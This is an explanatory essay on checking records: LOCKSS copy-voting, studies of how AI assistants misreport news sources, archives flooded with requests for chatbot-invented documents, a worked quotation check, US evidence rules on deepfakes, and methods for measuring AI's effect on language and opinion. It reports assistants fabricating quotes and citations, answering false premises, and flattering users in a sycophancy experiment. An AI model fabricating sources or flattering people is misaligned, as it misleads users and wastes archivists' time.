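Somebody has to notice when a copy goes bad. LOCKSS, short for "Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe", is a system in which libraries' computers check one another's copies. It began in 1998 as the first specialised archive for academic literature, according to *pew research on link rot* (2024), a post on DSHR's Blog, and CLOCKSS uses the same technology. In outline, a check works like this:

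1. One library's computer chooses several others at random and sends each of them a new random number.
2. Each computer combines that number with its own copy of the document, hashes the result and returns the hash.
3. The first computer does the same calculation with its own copy and compares the answers.
4. If nearly all the others agree with it, it does nothing. If nearly all disagree, it fetches a fresh copy from the publisher or another library and checks again. If the answers are split, it alerts the staff.

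The random number prevents a common form of cheating, in which a library that has lost the document keeps returning a hash it saved earlier. Because the number is new each time, the library can calculate the right answer only if it still has the whole document.

Suppose nine libraries hold the council's minutes and someone breaks into one library's computer to delete the word "not" from a resolution. At the next check, that library's hash doesn't match the others, and its computer replaces the altered file. The intruder would have to change most of the copies to win the vote between them. LOCKSS runs its checks slowly so that an attacker can't force a rapid series of votes to spread a false version, and staff have time to investigate when a vote is split.

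LOCKSS also protects publishers' rights. A library normally gives a replacement only to another library that has shown, in earlier checks, that it had the same document, so a newcomer can't get a free copy by pretending that its own is damaged.

A flaw in the LOCKSS software could still affect many libraries at once. A majority can also be wrong. Suppose a newspaper quietly rewrites a 2019 article about the reactor, and one library saved it before the change while eight saved it afterwards. If the libraries treat all nine files as copies of one document, the vote could replace the only copy of the original with the rewritten version. They should store the two versions separately, with dates, and vote only among copies of the same version. The library that saved the original could then supply copies to the rest.

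## Checking a record that an AI system has found or summarised

The committee could get the council's minutes wrong if it read only an AI assistant's account of them, even if nine libraries held identical copies. Reeves (2026) reported in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

### How accurately assistants report their sources

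*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, tested four AI assistants on the news. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and told them to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing and context, and for whether the assistant had confused opinion with fact or added its own opinions.

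Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing was the most common problem. It was significantly flawed in 31% of answers because the cited page did not support the claim, or the answer gave no source or an unverifiable one. Significant errors of fact or quotation appeared in 20% of answers, including some of those with sourcing problems.

Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotes, 12% had significant errors in the quotes. Perplexity, for example, quoted the union leader Sharon Graham as saying that refuse workers in Birmingham "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions" without "any compensation". In the BBC article it cited, Graham said they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts" with "no mitigation". Someone who searched the article for Perplexity's wording would find nothing, and might wrongly conclude that Graham had made no such complaint.

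The broadcasters compete with assistants for readers, so they had some reason to grade strictly. The assistants have also changed a great deal since then, and were already improving at the time. Among answers that BBC journalists graded, the share with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between two rounds six months apart. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the EBU has been looking for ways to repeat the research regularly.

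In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues tested six newer chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions that they wrote from same-day BBC reports in six languages (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). The best four chatbots got more than 90% right, and GPT-5 got 85% right. When the researchers repeated the test on one day's questions without the answer options, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%.

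In more than 70% of the errors, the chatbot had found either nothing relevant or a different source on the same subject. For example, a BBC Hindi article said Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but English-language pages gave a figure of 10% to 12%, and chatbots based their answers on those pages. Such an answer can accurately reflect the page it came from and still misreport the record the user asked about.

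Citations were a poor guide to accuracy. GPT-5 cited at least one page in 98% of its answers but ranked fifth of the six for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited pages least often and ranked third. Three of the chatbots almost never cited the BBC, which tries to block AI companies' crawlers. These chatbots usually got the facts from another source, so a reader who followed the links would not reach the original report.

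Mistakes in the question reduced accuracy more. When the researchers added a subtle false detail to their questions, accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%, and the weakest model answered as if that detail were true 64% of the time. If a committee staff member asks why a councillor voted against the reactor when she actually abstained, an assistant may give a reason anyway.

Summarising a page already open is an easier task. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*, collected 41,331 summaries of American news articles from the assistants in Chrome, Edge and Comet, and used a language model to compare each sentence with the article. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences, contradicted 2.5% and left 14.7% unverifiable. The summaries the researchers read themselves had about ten sentences each, which suggests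 roughly one contradicted sentence in every four summaries.

In their summaries, the assistants also toned down 56% of the articles that expressed anger and made about 31% of the ideologically slanted ones more neutral. Many readers would welcome calmer summaries, but a committee using them to judge how angry people were about a reactor would underestimate the anger, even if every sentence was true. The assistants softened 41% of pro-Republican articles and 23% of anti-Republican ones, though Xia and colleagues think the difference may reflect how the articles expressed those views.

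AI chatbots can be more reliable than search engines. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test in which NPR and the rating company NewsGuard asked about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a test in which the British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but others presented outdated information as current or applied one UK nation's rules to all four.

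### Requests for documents that never existed

AI assistants sometimes cite records that do not exist. The International Committee of the Red Cross warns in its *Important notice* that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even archival platforms. Vergano gives the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository as examples in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*.

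The Library of Virginia told Vergano that ChatGPT now generates an estimated 15% of the reference questions it receives by email. Only some of those questions include invented citations. In a 2026 post, the library reported that the number of such questions was still growing.

Invented archival documents waste more time than invented books. A real book usually appears in several library catalogues, but a real unpublished letter may exist only in one box that nobody has fully described. Sarah Falls, who runs the Virginia library's services for researchers, told Vergano that "it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist." Emilia Marcyk, a librarian at Michigan State University, told the radio station WCMU (2026) that she can only explain where an article would be if it were real and report that it isn't there.

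A failed search can also make people suspect that an archive is hiding something. The Red Cross felt it had to explain that a missing reference does not mean it is withholding information, since the citation may be incomplete, another institution may hold the document, or a chatbot may have invented the reference. The Library of Virginia plans to ask researchers to vet their references and disclose which ones came from AI, and will probably limit how long its staff spend on each search.

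Chatbots can decline to answer, so the Red Cross notice goes too far when it states that they always produce an answer and cannot indicate that no information exists. In the EBU's tests, however, they declined only 17 of 3,113 questions. *AI for Archival Research?*, from Hagley, an American library and archive, accepts that researchers will search with AI and asks them to check the archive's own databases to confirm whatever they find.

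### Six steps for a disputed quotation

Suppose an assistant tells the committee that Councillor Reed said "I cannot support keeping this reactor open" at the council meeting on March 14, 2019. It cites file CC/1187 at the county archive. Reed denies having said it. In this invented case, the committee's staff could check the quotation as follows:

1. **Find the record at its holder.** Staff search the archive's own catalogue instead of relying on the assistant's link. File CC/1187 is about drains, but the catalogue also lists the council's minutes for that date.
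2. **Confirm its identifier and context.** The minutes have the right date and file code. They record that Reed "could not support keeping the reactor open until the inspectors published their report". The assistant had turned the clerk's summary into Reed's own words and left out the condition.
3. **Recompute the hash, or validate the signature if there is one.** The PDF matches the hash in the archive's log. The archive made that PDF in June 2026, so staff also check the Word file from the council, which matches the hash that the archive recorded when it arrived.
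4. **Check the date evidence.** The archive obtained a trusted timestamp for the Word file in January 2023. This shows that the file existed by then, but not that it existed in 2019.
5. **Compare an independent copy.** A web archive captured the minutes from the council's website on April 2, 2019, and the wording is the same. The text is therefore older than ChatGPT, and nobody has changed that passage since.
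6. **Judge whether the content is reliable.** The clerk attended the meeting, and the chair signed the minutes at the next one, when Reed could have objected. On the recording, Reed mentions the inspectors' report, but part of the sentence is inaudible.

The committee can report, citing the minutes, that Reed opposed keeping the reactor open until the inspectors published their report. It should not quote the sentence as Reed's own words.

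The quickest steps come first, and they catch the errors that assistants make most often. A catalogue search takes a few minutes, while arranging access to a recording may take weeks. The hash, the timestamp and the second copy could not have exposed the assistant's mistake, because the archive's file was intact. They would have mattered if someone had accused the archive or the council of rewriting the minutes.

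If staff can't find the document, they should write down where they looked and record it as "not found" instead of "fake". They should also save the assistant's answer with its date.

### Where automated checks fail

In *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested for NewsGuard whether chatbots can tell if a video is genuine. They made 20 videos of known falsehoods with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and removed the visible Sora logo with a free tool. They then asked three chatbots whether each video was real and whether AI had generated it.

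| Chatbot | Failures without the logo | Failures with the logo |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% |

NewsGuard counted a refusal to answer as a failure, which is harsh, since "I can't tell" would have been an honest reply. But the chatbots rarely disclosed that they could not detect AI content, doing so in only 2.5% to 13% of the tests. Grok attributed one logo to "Sora News", a broadcaster that does not exist. OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated.

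Gemini correctly identified all five images that NewsGuard had made with Google's image generator, even after their watermarks were removed. Google also adds an invisible SynthID mark to such images, and Gemini can check for it. A negative result means only that Gemini found no Google mark, so it would not rule out that a video was made with another generator, such as Sora.

Chatbots also reject genuine footage. Full Fact found that Grok had misidentified a Metropolitan Police video of a crowd at a London rally as footage of a 2020 anti-lockdown protest, and had said a fire in Glasgow was in Tel Aviv.

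Specialised detectors perform better, but when forgeries are rare, even a good detector can flag more genuine records than forged ones. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 old letters are forgeries. A detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine letters, so it flags 18 forgeries and about 20 genuine letters. If the committee discarded every flagged letter, more than half of the discarded letters would be genuine. The error rate can also be far higher on unfamiliar material, as it was for Open Pangram on pages that mixed languages.

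Software that checks Content Credentials may also reject an honest newspaper's signature because the software does not use C2PA's interim list, or accept a forgery such as Buchanan's AI-generated picture. Staff should therefore record which test failed, not just that the file "failed". If the software does not recognise the signer, a second validator with a different trust list can often resolve the problem. If the hash does not match, staff need the original file.

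### Getting help from AI without having to trust it

AI is still the only practical way to search some collections. The committee can search with it safely if the assistant has to return exact passages, each with the record's identifier and its place in the file. A simple program can then check whether each passage appears in the archive's copy. It would flag the quotation "I cannot support keeping this reactor open" because those words are not in the minutes.

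The program can ignore line breaks and quotation mark style, but it should not accept near matches. If someone drops "not" from a 20-word sentence, 95% of the words remain, so a program that accepted any match above 90% would accept the reversed sentence. With scanned newspapers, the program can match only the text that another program extracted from the image, so a person should look at the scan before the committee quotes from it.

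An exact quotation can still mislead when it is taken out of context. If the assistant had returned only "could not support keeping the reactor open", the program would have found those words in the minutes. The program should therefore display the whole paragraph around each match, and a person should decide whether it supports the assistant's claim.

Matching also cannot reveal what the assistant left out. Suppose the assistant searches 900 letters to the editor and returns 20 about radiation. Staff read a random 100 of the other 880 and find none on the subject. The assistant could still have missed more letters than it found. If it had missed 25, a sample of that size would contain none of them about 5% of the time. If staff read 300 letters and found none, they could be about 95% confident that it had missed no more than seven.

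Asking a second chatbot to check the first is less useful than it seems. Suzgun and colleagues found similar wrong substitutions in answers from all four companies' models, probably because their search systems share weaknesses. They also found that when a model retrieved the right source, it almost always extracted the right answer. The committee's staff should therefore spend most of their time checking whether the assistant found the right records, and enough of them.

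### How American courts authenticate evidence

US federal courts apply different rules to whether a document is authentic and whether its statements are true. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that offers a document must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party claims. Testimony from a witness who recognises the document may be enough. The standard is low because the other side can still dispute authenticity in front of the jury, which makes the final decision on it.

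Under Rule 902(14), in force since December 2017, a qualified person can certify in writing that a copy of a digital file is identical to the original, usually because their hashes match. No technician then has to testify, but the other side must receive notice and a fair chance to object. In such a court, the county archivist could certify a copy of the council's Word file this way, but the certificate would not show that the clerk had reported Reed correctly.

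The hearsay rule generally stops a party from using a statement made outside the trial to prove that what it says is true, because the other side could not cross-examine the person when they made it. Rule 803(16) makes an exception for old documents that the party has shown to be authentic. Until 2017, the exception covered any such document at least 20 years old. The rule-makers then limited it to documents prepared before January 1, 1998, because they feared that huge numbers of unreliable emails and web pages would soon be old enough to qualify.

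A separate rule still lets a party authenticate a document partly by its age, if it is at least 20 years old, was found where a genuine one would probably be, and has nothing suspicious about its condition. So in 2026 the age of an email from 2003 could help show that it is authentic, but would not make it admissible as proof of what it states. The minister's letter from 1987, which falsely denied that a safety report existed, could qualify under both rules. The exception would let a jury consider the letter, but the other side would still have to produce the report to show that the denial was a lie.

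In August 2025, rule-makers also published a proposed Rule 707, which covers AI output that a party offers as evidence without an expert witness. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, May 2026) explained that the committee did not yet recommend adopting the rule. The committee's revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, and would require notice to the other side. Under that draft, a party that used AI to classify opinions in 900 letters might need someone who could defend the method. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule could not take effect for more than three years.

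None of these rules is specifically about deepfakes, but courts can already punish people who submit them. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in Alameda County, California, the plaintiffs submitted a video that supposedly showed a witness speaking. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed its flat voice and repeated facial expressions and concluded that it was a deepfake. She dismissed the case in September 2025 and refused in November to reconsider. California's state courts have their own evidence rules, so the decision does not bind federal judges. Judges cannot count on finding such flaws in newer AI video.

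A draft federal rule, 901(c), would set a procedure for disputes over alleged deepfakes. According to the law firm Baker Botts, a party that called an item a deepfake would first have to make a threshold showing that AI had fabricated it. The party offering the item would then have to prove that it was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than Rule 901 usually requires. The first requirement would stop a party from casting doubt on every inconvenient video without supporting the claim.

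The committee has not proposed the draft for adoption. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, by LCJ, an American group that campaigns on court procedure, notes that the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether either rule is needed. The best evidence of fabrication may be on the phone that supposedly recorded the video, which the party offering the video usually has. The 901(c) threshold would therefore be fair only if the judge first let the challenger's expert examine the phone and the original file.

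## Using old records to measure AI's influence

Once the committee trusts its old records, it can use them to estimate how far AI assistants have changed what people write and think about nuclear power. The usual method is to take a dated baseline, project what would have happened without AI, compare the projection with what happened, and test other explanations for the difference.

In an invented example, polls show support for nuclear power rising by one point a year, from 40% in 2017 to 45% in 2022. If that trend had continued, support would have reached 49% in 2026. Support in the 2026 poll is 56%, seven points above the trend. Someone who subtracted the 2022 figure instead would report 11 points and attribute to AI four points that the earlier trend explains.

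The seven points could still come from energy prices or a new government. The committee could check its method with a placebo test, in which it pretends that assistants arrived earlier. It could use polls from 2010 to 2015 to project support in 2019, before ChatGPT. If it found an "excess" of six points in that year, seven points in 2026 would be little evidence of AI's influence.

The committee could also compare people who use assistants with people who don't. If support rose eight points above trend among users and five among everyone else, assistants might account for the three-point difference. But people choose whether to use an assistant, so the two groups may differ in other ways, and those who don't use one may still read newspapers that AI helped to write.

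More data of the same kind will not show whether assistants or energy prices raised support. Sosa and Betancourt (2026) prove in *Statistics in the Age of AI* that if two explanations predict exactly the same observations, no method can tell them apart, however much data or computing power it has. If both explanations predict a seven-point rise everywhere, ten times as many polls would only measure that rise more precisely. The committee would need a different kind of evidence, such as the level of support in a region where energy prices did not rise.

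### Excess words in medical abstracts

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of this kind, analyzed 15.1 million English abstracts published from 2010 to 2024 and listed in PubMed, an index of medical research. Its method comes from Covid studies that compared the number of deaths with the number expected in a normal year.

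For each word, they calculated the share of abstracts that contained it each year. They then projected the 2024 share from the two years before ChatGPT could have had any effect, leaving out 2023 because AI might already have influenced it:

expected share in 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × (share in 2022 − share in 2021)

If a word appeared in 4% of abstracts in 2021 and 4.5% in 2022, its expected share in 2024 would be 5.5%. If it actually appeared in 10%, the excess would be 4.5 points. When a word became less common between 2021 and 2022, the researchers assumed it would stay at its 2022 level rather than keep falling, which avoids overstating the excess.

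The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, and "delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected. Earlier sudden changes in vocabulary looked different. In 2021, during the pandemic, the method found 190 excess words, and nearly all of them concerned the subject matter, such as "respiratory", because researchers had a new disease to write about. In 2024 it found 454, and nearly all were matters of style, such as "intricate" and "notably", which no new discovery would require researchers to use.

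Any single word appears in only some AI-assisted abstracts, so Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a set. A set of 291 rarer words gave an excess of 13.6 percentage points, and a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4. They averaged the two and concluded that AI had helped with at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024, or roughly 200,000 papers a year.

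The true share is probably higher, because some AI-assisted abstracts contain none of the chosen words, and others contain one that the researcher would have used anyway. Neither kind adds to the excess. Suppose AI helps with 300 of 1,000 abstracts, and a chosen word appears in 60% of those but in 20% of the ones people write alone. The word then appears in 180 + 140 = 320 abstracts. Without AI it would have appeared in 200, so the excess is 120 abstracts, or 12%, even though AI helped with 30%.

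The figure could also be too high. If researchers picked up "crucial" from reading AI text and used it in their own writing, the method would count them as AI users. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge this but expect the effect to be much smaller and slower than that of direct use. The method also cannot identify which abstracts AI helped with, or whether it corrected a comma or wrote a whole paragraph.

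### A higher estimate, and how it could go wrong

In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) improved the calculation and applied it to 1.2 million full papers. They projected from 2018 to 2022 data and corrected for abstracts that would have contained a marker word anyway.

The word "these" illustrates the correction. It appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, compared with an expected 33%, so the simple excess is 17 points. But AI could add the word only to the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it, so at least 17/67 of abstracts, or 25%, must have had AI help. In general, if *q* is the observed share and *p* the expected share, the minimum is (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*).

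That is still a minimum, because AI doesn't add "these" to every text it helps write. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore chose sets of words so large that almost any AI-assisted paper would contain at least one of the words, and treated the result as an estimate of the true share of AI-assisted papers. On simulated data, the estimate was accurate to within two percentage points. For December 2025, they estimated that 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers showed signs of AI help. A full paper counts if AI helped with any part of it. Among passages of equal length, they found signs of AI help in 68% from discussion sections and 32% from methods sections.

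Larger sets of marker words make the estimate more sensitive to the projection of how people would have written without AI. In Holzwarth and colleagues' comparison of countries, 83% of papers from 2022 already contained at least one marker word, and 95% of papers from 2025 did. If the share without AI would have stayed at 83%, the formula gives an AI share of 71%. If it would have risen to 87% because people's own vocabulary was changing, the formula gives 62%. Holzwarth and colleagues report 68%, and they accept that a straight line drawn through 2018 to 2022 becomes less reliable each year. Surveys of researchers have found similarly high use, though, including one from mid-2025 in which over 70% said they used AI for writing assistance.

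Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, ran the placebo test on almost 400,000 abstracts. For the years before ChatGPT, when the true excess was zero, the method estimated an excess of at most 2.9 points. For 2026, it estimated 33 points. The verb 시사하다, meaning "suggest", appeared in 21.4% of abstracts, about four times the expected share.

An early version of the analysis gave a misleading result: some terms appeared at 30 times their expected frequency in a year before ChatGPT existed, because the mix of journals and the headings inside abstracts had changed. Lee fixed both problems before measuring anything else. The committee's newspaper articles could mislead the committee in the same way if some newspapers have disappeared from the web since 2019 and others have changed their page templates.

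Lee also checked whether Korean researchers had simply moved to new subjects. When Lee kept only words that three language models all classed as style, the excess fell from 33 points to 14.7. But when Lee matched each abstract with an older one on a similar subject in the same journal, the excess was 34.1 points. Applying the method of Holzwarth and colleagues to the same abstracts gave 72.1%. The rise is well established, but the share of abstracts that produced it is much less certain. Topaz and Bahl, whom Lee cites, object that nobody has calibrated word counts as a measure of how many people use AI.

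### From written words to speech

Live conversation can show whether people have absorbed AI's vocabulary, because they can't paste AI text into it as a researcher can into an abstract. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked in podcasts for words that ChatGPT uses especially often. Their revised version from July 2026 covers 824,634 episodes, which they selected with software that separates spontaneous from scripted talk.

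The researchers built a synthetic control rather than extending a straight line. For "delve", they found a blend of other words whose combined use had changed in the same way before ChatGPT's release, and used it to estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. In science and technology podcasts, people used the word about 44% more than this estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had appeared in any of 28 earlier months, they found almost no change.

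Use of "delve" did not rise in sports podcasts, and by early 2026 its use in science and technology podcasts had fallen to 15% below the estimate. By then newspapers and social media had made the word notorious as a sign of AI, and newer models used it less. A committee tracking only "delve" would conclude that AI's influence had disappeared, even though use of "boast" and "meticulous" remained elevated.

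The study depended on the audio of old recordings. Yakura and colleagues noticed that "um" suddenly became more common in YouTube's transcripts from about May 2020. They suspected that YouTube had changed its transcription software, so they transcribed every recording again with a single program. This would have been impossible if archives had kept only the transcripts.

Podcasts cannot show whether a speaker picked up a word from ChatGPT, from an article that ChatGPT wrote, or from another guest. Yakura and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used particular words, such as "mug" instead of "cup". Three minutes after the game, participants described new pictures aloud, using the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 had noticed the pattern. A short conversation can evidently change someone's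 vocabulary, at least for a few minutes.

A separate study of 22.1 million words from unscripted podcasts, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), found a moderate rise in AI-associated words and no clear change in their synonyms. The study does not establish whether AI caused the rise. Yakura and colleagues make a stronger causal case because they used placebo dates and an experiment, though they admit that ChatGPT may also have influenced their comparison words.

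### Experiments on opinion

Someone who starts saying "delve" instead of "explore" may still hold the same opinion about nuclear power. To learn whether AI changes opinions, researchers can randomly choose who gets access to it. The opinions of the people without access then show what would have happened without AI, so researchers don't have to estimate that by projecting a trend.

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues. Some used an AI assistant whose suggestions for finishing their sentences favoured one side. The issues included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In a survey afterwards, people who had used the assistant expressed views closer to its position, and most had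 not noticed the bias. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that warning people before or after the task didn't help.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this could happen. People writing with an assistant spent less effort recalling their own ideas and more on judging and developing the ones it offered. But the researchers in the autocomplete experiments deliberately biased their assistant, so their results show what such a tool can do but don't measure what ordinary assistants are doing now.

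Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested an ordinary chatbot. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or whether to support a policy. People said which way they were leaning, and then either talked to the chatbot or went straight to their decision. The chatbot flattered them and raised more arguments for their side than against it. It brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82.3% of the 249 experts surveyed had predicted that it would drive them apart.

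Political opinions may behave differently. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals with one of six AI models, or chat about travel instead. Among those who discussed policy, the spread of opinion grew by about 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 10, but the difference from the travel group could have been due to chance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of growing disagreement, though it suggests that the committee cannot assume AI makes everyone's views more alike.

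AI makes people's views *look* more alike in writing. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. An AI model then wrote a version for each person, who could edit it until it reflected their opinion. People edited the AI's version only 23% of the time, and usually preferred it to their own.

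Readers who did not know which writers had used AI thought the AI-assisted writers held more extreme opinions (by 4.5 points out of 100), were more confident (by 7.8) and were less angry (by 3.7). They also saw less variety among these writers on 22 of 29 measures. Everyone had stated their opinion before the AI wrote anything. So if the committee compared letters from 2019 with AI-assisted letters from 2026, it could report that opinions had become more extreme when only the writing had changed.

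These experiments still needed earlier records, some only minutes old. Conlon and Schwardmann needed each person's initial leaning, and Röttger and colleagues needed each writer's own paragraph. None of the experiments could measure the effect of consulting an assistant every day for three years.

### When the baseline already contains AI

AI influence in a baseline makes the measured change too small. Let *a* be the share of current items that AI influenced, *c* the share of baseline items that it influenced, and *d* how much its influence shifts what the committee is measuring. AI shifts the current average by *a* × *d* and the baseline average by *c* × *d*, so the measured change is (*a* − *c*) × *d* instead of *a* × *d*.

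Suppose the committee scores articles from 0 to 100 for how favourable they are to nuclear power. AI help raises an article's score by 10 points, and AI helped with 60% of this year's articles. AI has therefore raised the average by six points, but the committee will find that only if its baseline is clean:

| AI-influenced share of the baseline | Measured change |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6 points |
| 10% | 5 points |
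| 40% | 2 points |
| 60% | 0 points |

A baseline can deteriorate quickly. Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI help in 19% of full papers from 2023, 52% from 2024 and 77% from 2025. If AI help had the same effect in each year, comparing 2025 papers with those from 2023 would miss about a quarter of AI's overall effect, and comparing them with those from 2024 would miss about two-thirds.

If the committee knew *c*, it could correct for this by multiplying the measured change by *a*/(*a* − *c*). With a baseline share of 40%, the measured two points become 2 × 0.6/0.2 = 6, which is correct. But if the committee thought the baseline share was 50%, it would get 12. The more contaminated the baseline is, the more the committee needs the correction and the less reliable the correction becomes.

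The formula also assumes that AI shifts the measure by the same amount in both periods, but this shift can differ as models change. If older assistants raised scores by 15 points and influenced 40% of baseline articles, while newer ones raise them by 10 points and influence 60% of current articles, both averages rise by six points. The committee would find no change even though AI influenced a larger share of articles.

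Experiments have the same problem. If a fifth of the people in a "no AI" group secretly use an assistant, as some online survey respondents do, a true effect of 10 points will appear as 8.

### Asking a model trained on old text

Researchers can also use a clean baseline by training a language model on it and asking the model questions. In April 2026, researchers including Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released Talkie, a model they trained only on text published before 1931. According to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Data Trained This AI Model*, much of that text came from a collection of nearly a million volumes from Harvard's libraries. Talkie answers questions about early aviation fluently but has trouble with questions about the Second World War.

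Talkie's developers want to know whether a model can work out ideas that people first had after its training text was written. If a model has read about relativity, researchers can't tell whether it could have come up with the theory itself, so the experiment requires a strict cut-off date for the training text. Talkie, whose training text is decades old, has already written new computer code after seeing a few short examples.

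However, some text from after the cut-off gets into talkie's training data, because some old books have the wrong date in the catalogue and others contain modern introductions or revisions. As a result, talkie sometimes produces information from after the cut-off. This again contaminates the baseline, and the problem is harder to inspect because a reader cannot search the model for the page that caused it.

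In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, Polay, Farr and Jack, three doctoral students who use AI in archival research, object to presenting such a model as a voice from 1930. The model learned only from printed English sources, which leave out handwritten letters and people who wrote in other languages. The students expect that wealthy white men wrote most of those sources. Historians have spent decades recovering other lives, for example by tracing enslaved people through colonial ledgers, but much of that evidence isn't in a form a model could read.

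They asked talkie whether it would let a Black professor teach its child, and it answered no and defended segregation. Many people in 1930 would have agreed, but many others, including Black professors, would not have. A casual user could easily mistake the answer for what everyone thought. The developers kept such views in the training text because they thought removing them would distort the historical record. The public version now hides some answers behind a warning. Polay and colleagues reply that the choice of sources had already distorted the record, and that a useful warning would state how narrow the perspective is.

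They also complain that the developers have not released the training data or enough evidence to test the claims about prediction. Without the data, outsiders cannot check whether an opinion came from many newspapers or a single pamphlet.

The committee could imagine a similar model trained on everything published about nuclear power up to 2021. Copyright, which determined the cutoff date for talkie's training data, would be the first obstacle. Even with permission to use the texts, the committee could not treat 1,000 answers from the model about whether reactors are safe as a poll of 1,000 people, because the answers would reflect who got into print, how often publishers repeated what they wrote, and how the developers trained the model to respond. The model could suggest arguments and phrases to look for in the original articles, but the committee should cite the articles themselves.

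### Change is not the same as harm

Talkie's answer about the professor shows that an old judgment can be worse than the one that replaced it. A baseline from before ChatGPT shows what people thought then, but gives no reason to prefer those views to later ones.

Some of the changes AI causes are probably improvements. *Just the Facts* (2026) examines conversations in which an AI reduces people's belief in conspiracy theories by giving them evidence and counterarguments. In a before-and-after comparison, this effect would look much like that of the biased writing assistant, because in both cases people moved towards the AI's position.

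When a question has a right answer, the committee can compare both judgments with it. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, AI advice improved people's accuracy on the objective tasks by 0.12 standard deviations, so at least some of the convergence came from more people getting the answer right. The committee could ask people how much radiation they think escaped from the reactor in 2019, then check their answers against the inspectors' measurements.

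The question of whether to build more reactors has no such answer, since it depends partly on how people weigh cost, risk and climate change. For questions like this, Hewitt and colleagues propose judging the process instead. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, questions opposing experts and discusses the subject in small groups. Organisers record the participants' opinions before and after. If AI conversations move people in the same direction as these discussions, that is some evidence the influence is legitimate.

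The records came from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023 and covered 65 proposals, including one to encourage new nuclear plants. Across the proposals, the shifts after AI conversations tended to match the shifts after deliberation, while the travel group showed no such pattern. The polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but the AI conversations did not.

This standard has weaknesses, which Hewitt and colleagues largely acknowledge. Someone has to choose the experts and write the briefings. Old polls go out of date, and the researchers left out immigration because the facts had changed too much. An AI might also give people better information than the organisers did, and then score badly for moving their views the other way. Flattering people can also produce the same shift as informing them.

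Asking people whether they approve of the change is of limited help. Most people who used the biased autocomplete did not know it was biased. The writers studied by Röttger and colleagues disliked the idea of AI making their politics seem more extreme, yet they usually chose the AI's paragraph. Warning another group about the problem made no reliable difference. The committee would get different answers depending on whether it asked if they liked the text or if they liked what it did to their views.

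The committee's saved AI answers and the reasons people gave for changing their minds can help it judge a change in opinion. The polls could show the same seven-point rise in support for the reactor from different causes. If support rose because assistants corrected an exaggerated rumour about the 2019 leak, and the inspectors' report confirms the correction, the committee has good reason to welcome the change. It should be worried if support rose because assistants never mentioned the leak.

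## Whether people believe authentic records

Suppose the committee publishes the recording of the 2019 council meeting with its hash, timestamp and the archive's custody history, and Councillor Reed tells a radio station that AI generated the recording. Anyone who runs the checks will find good evidence against Reed's claim, but most listeners will hear only the denial and decide whom to believe without checking.

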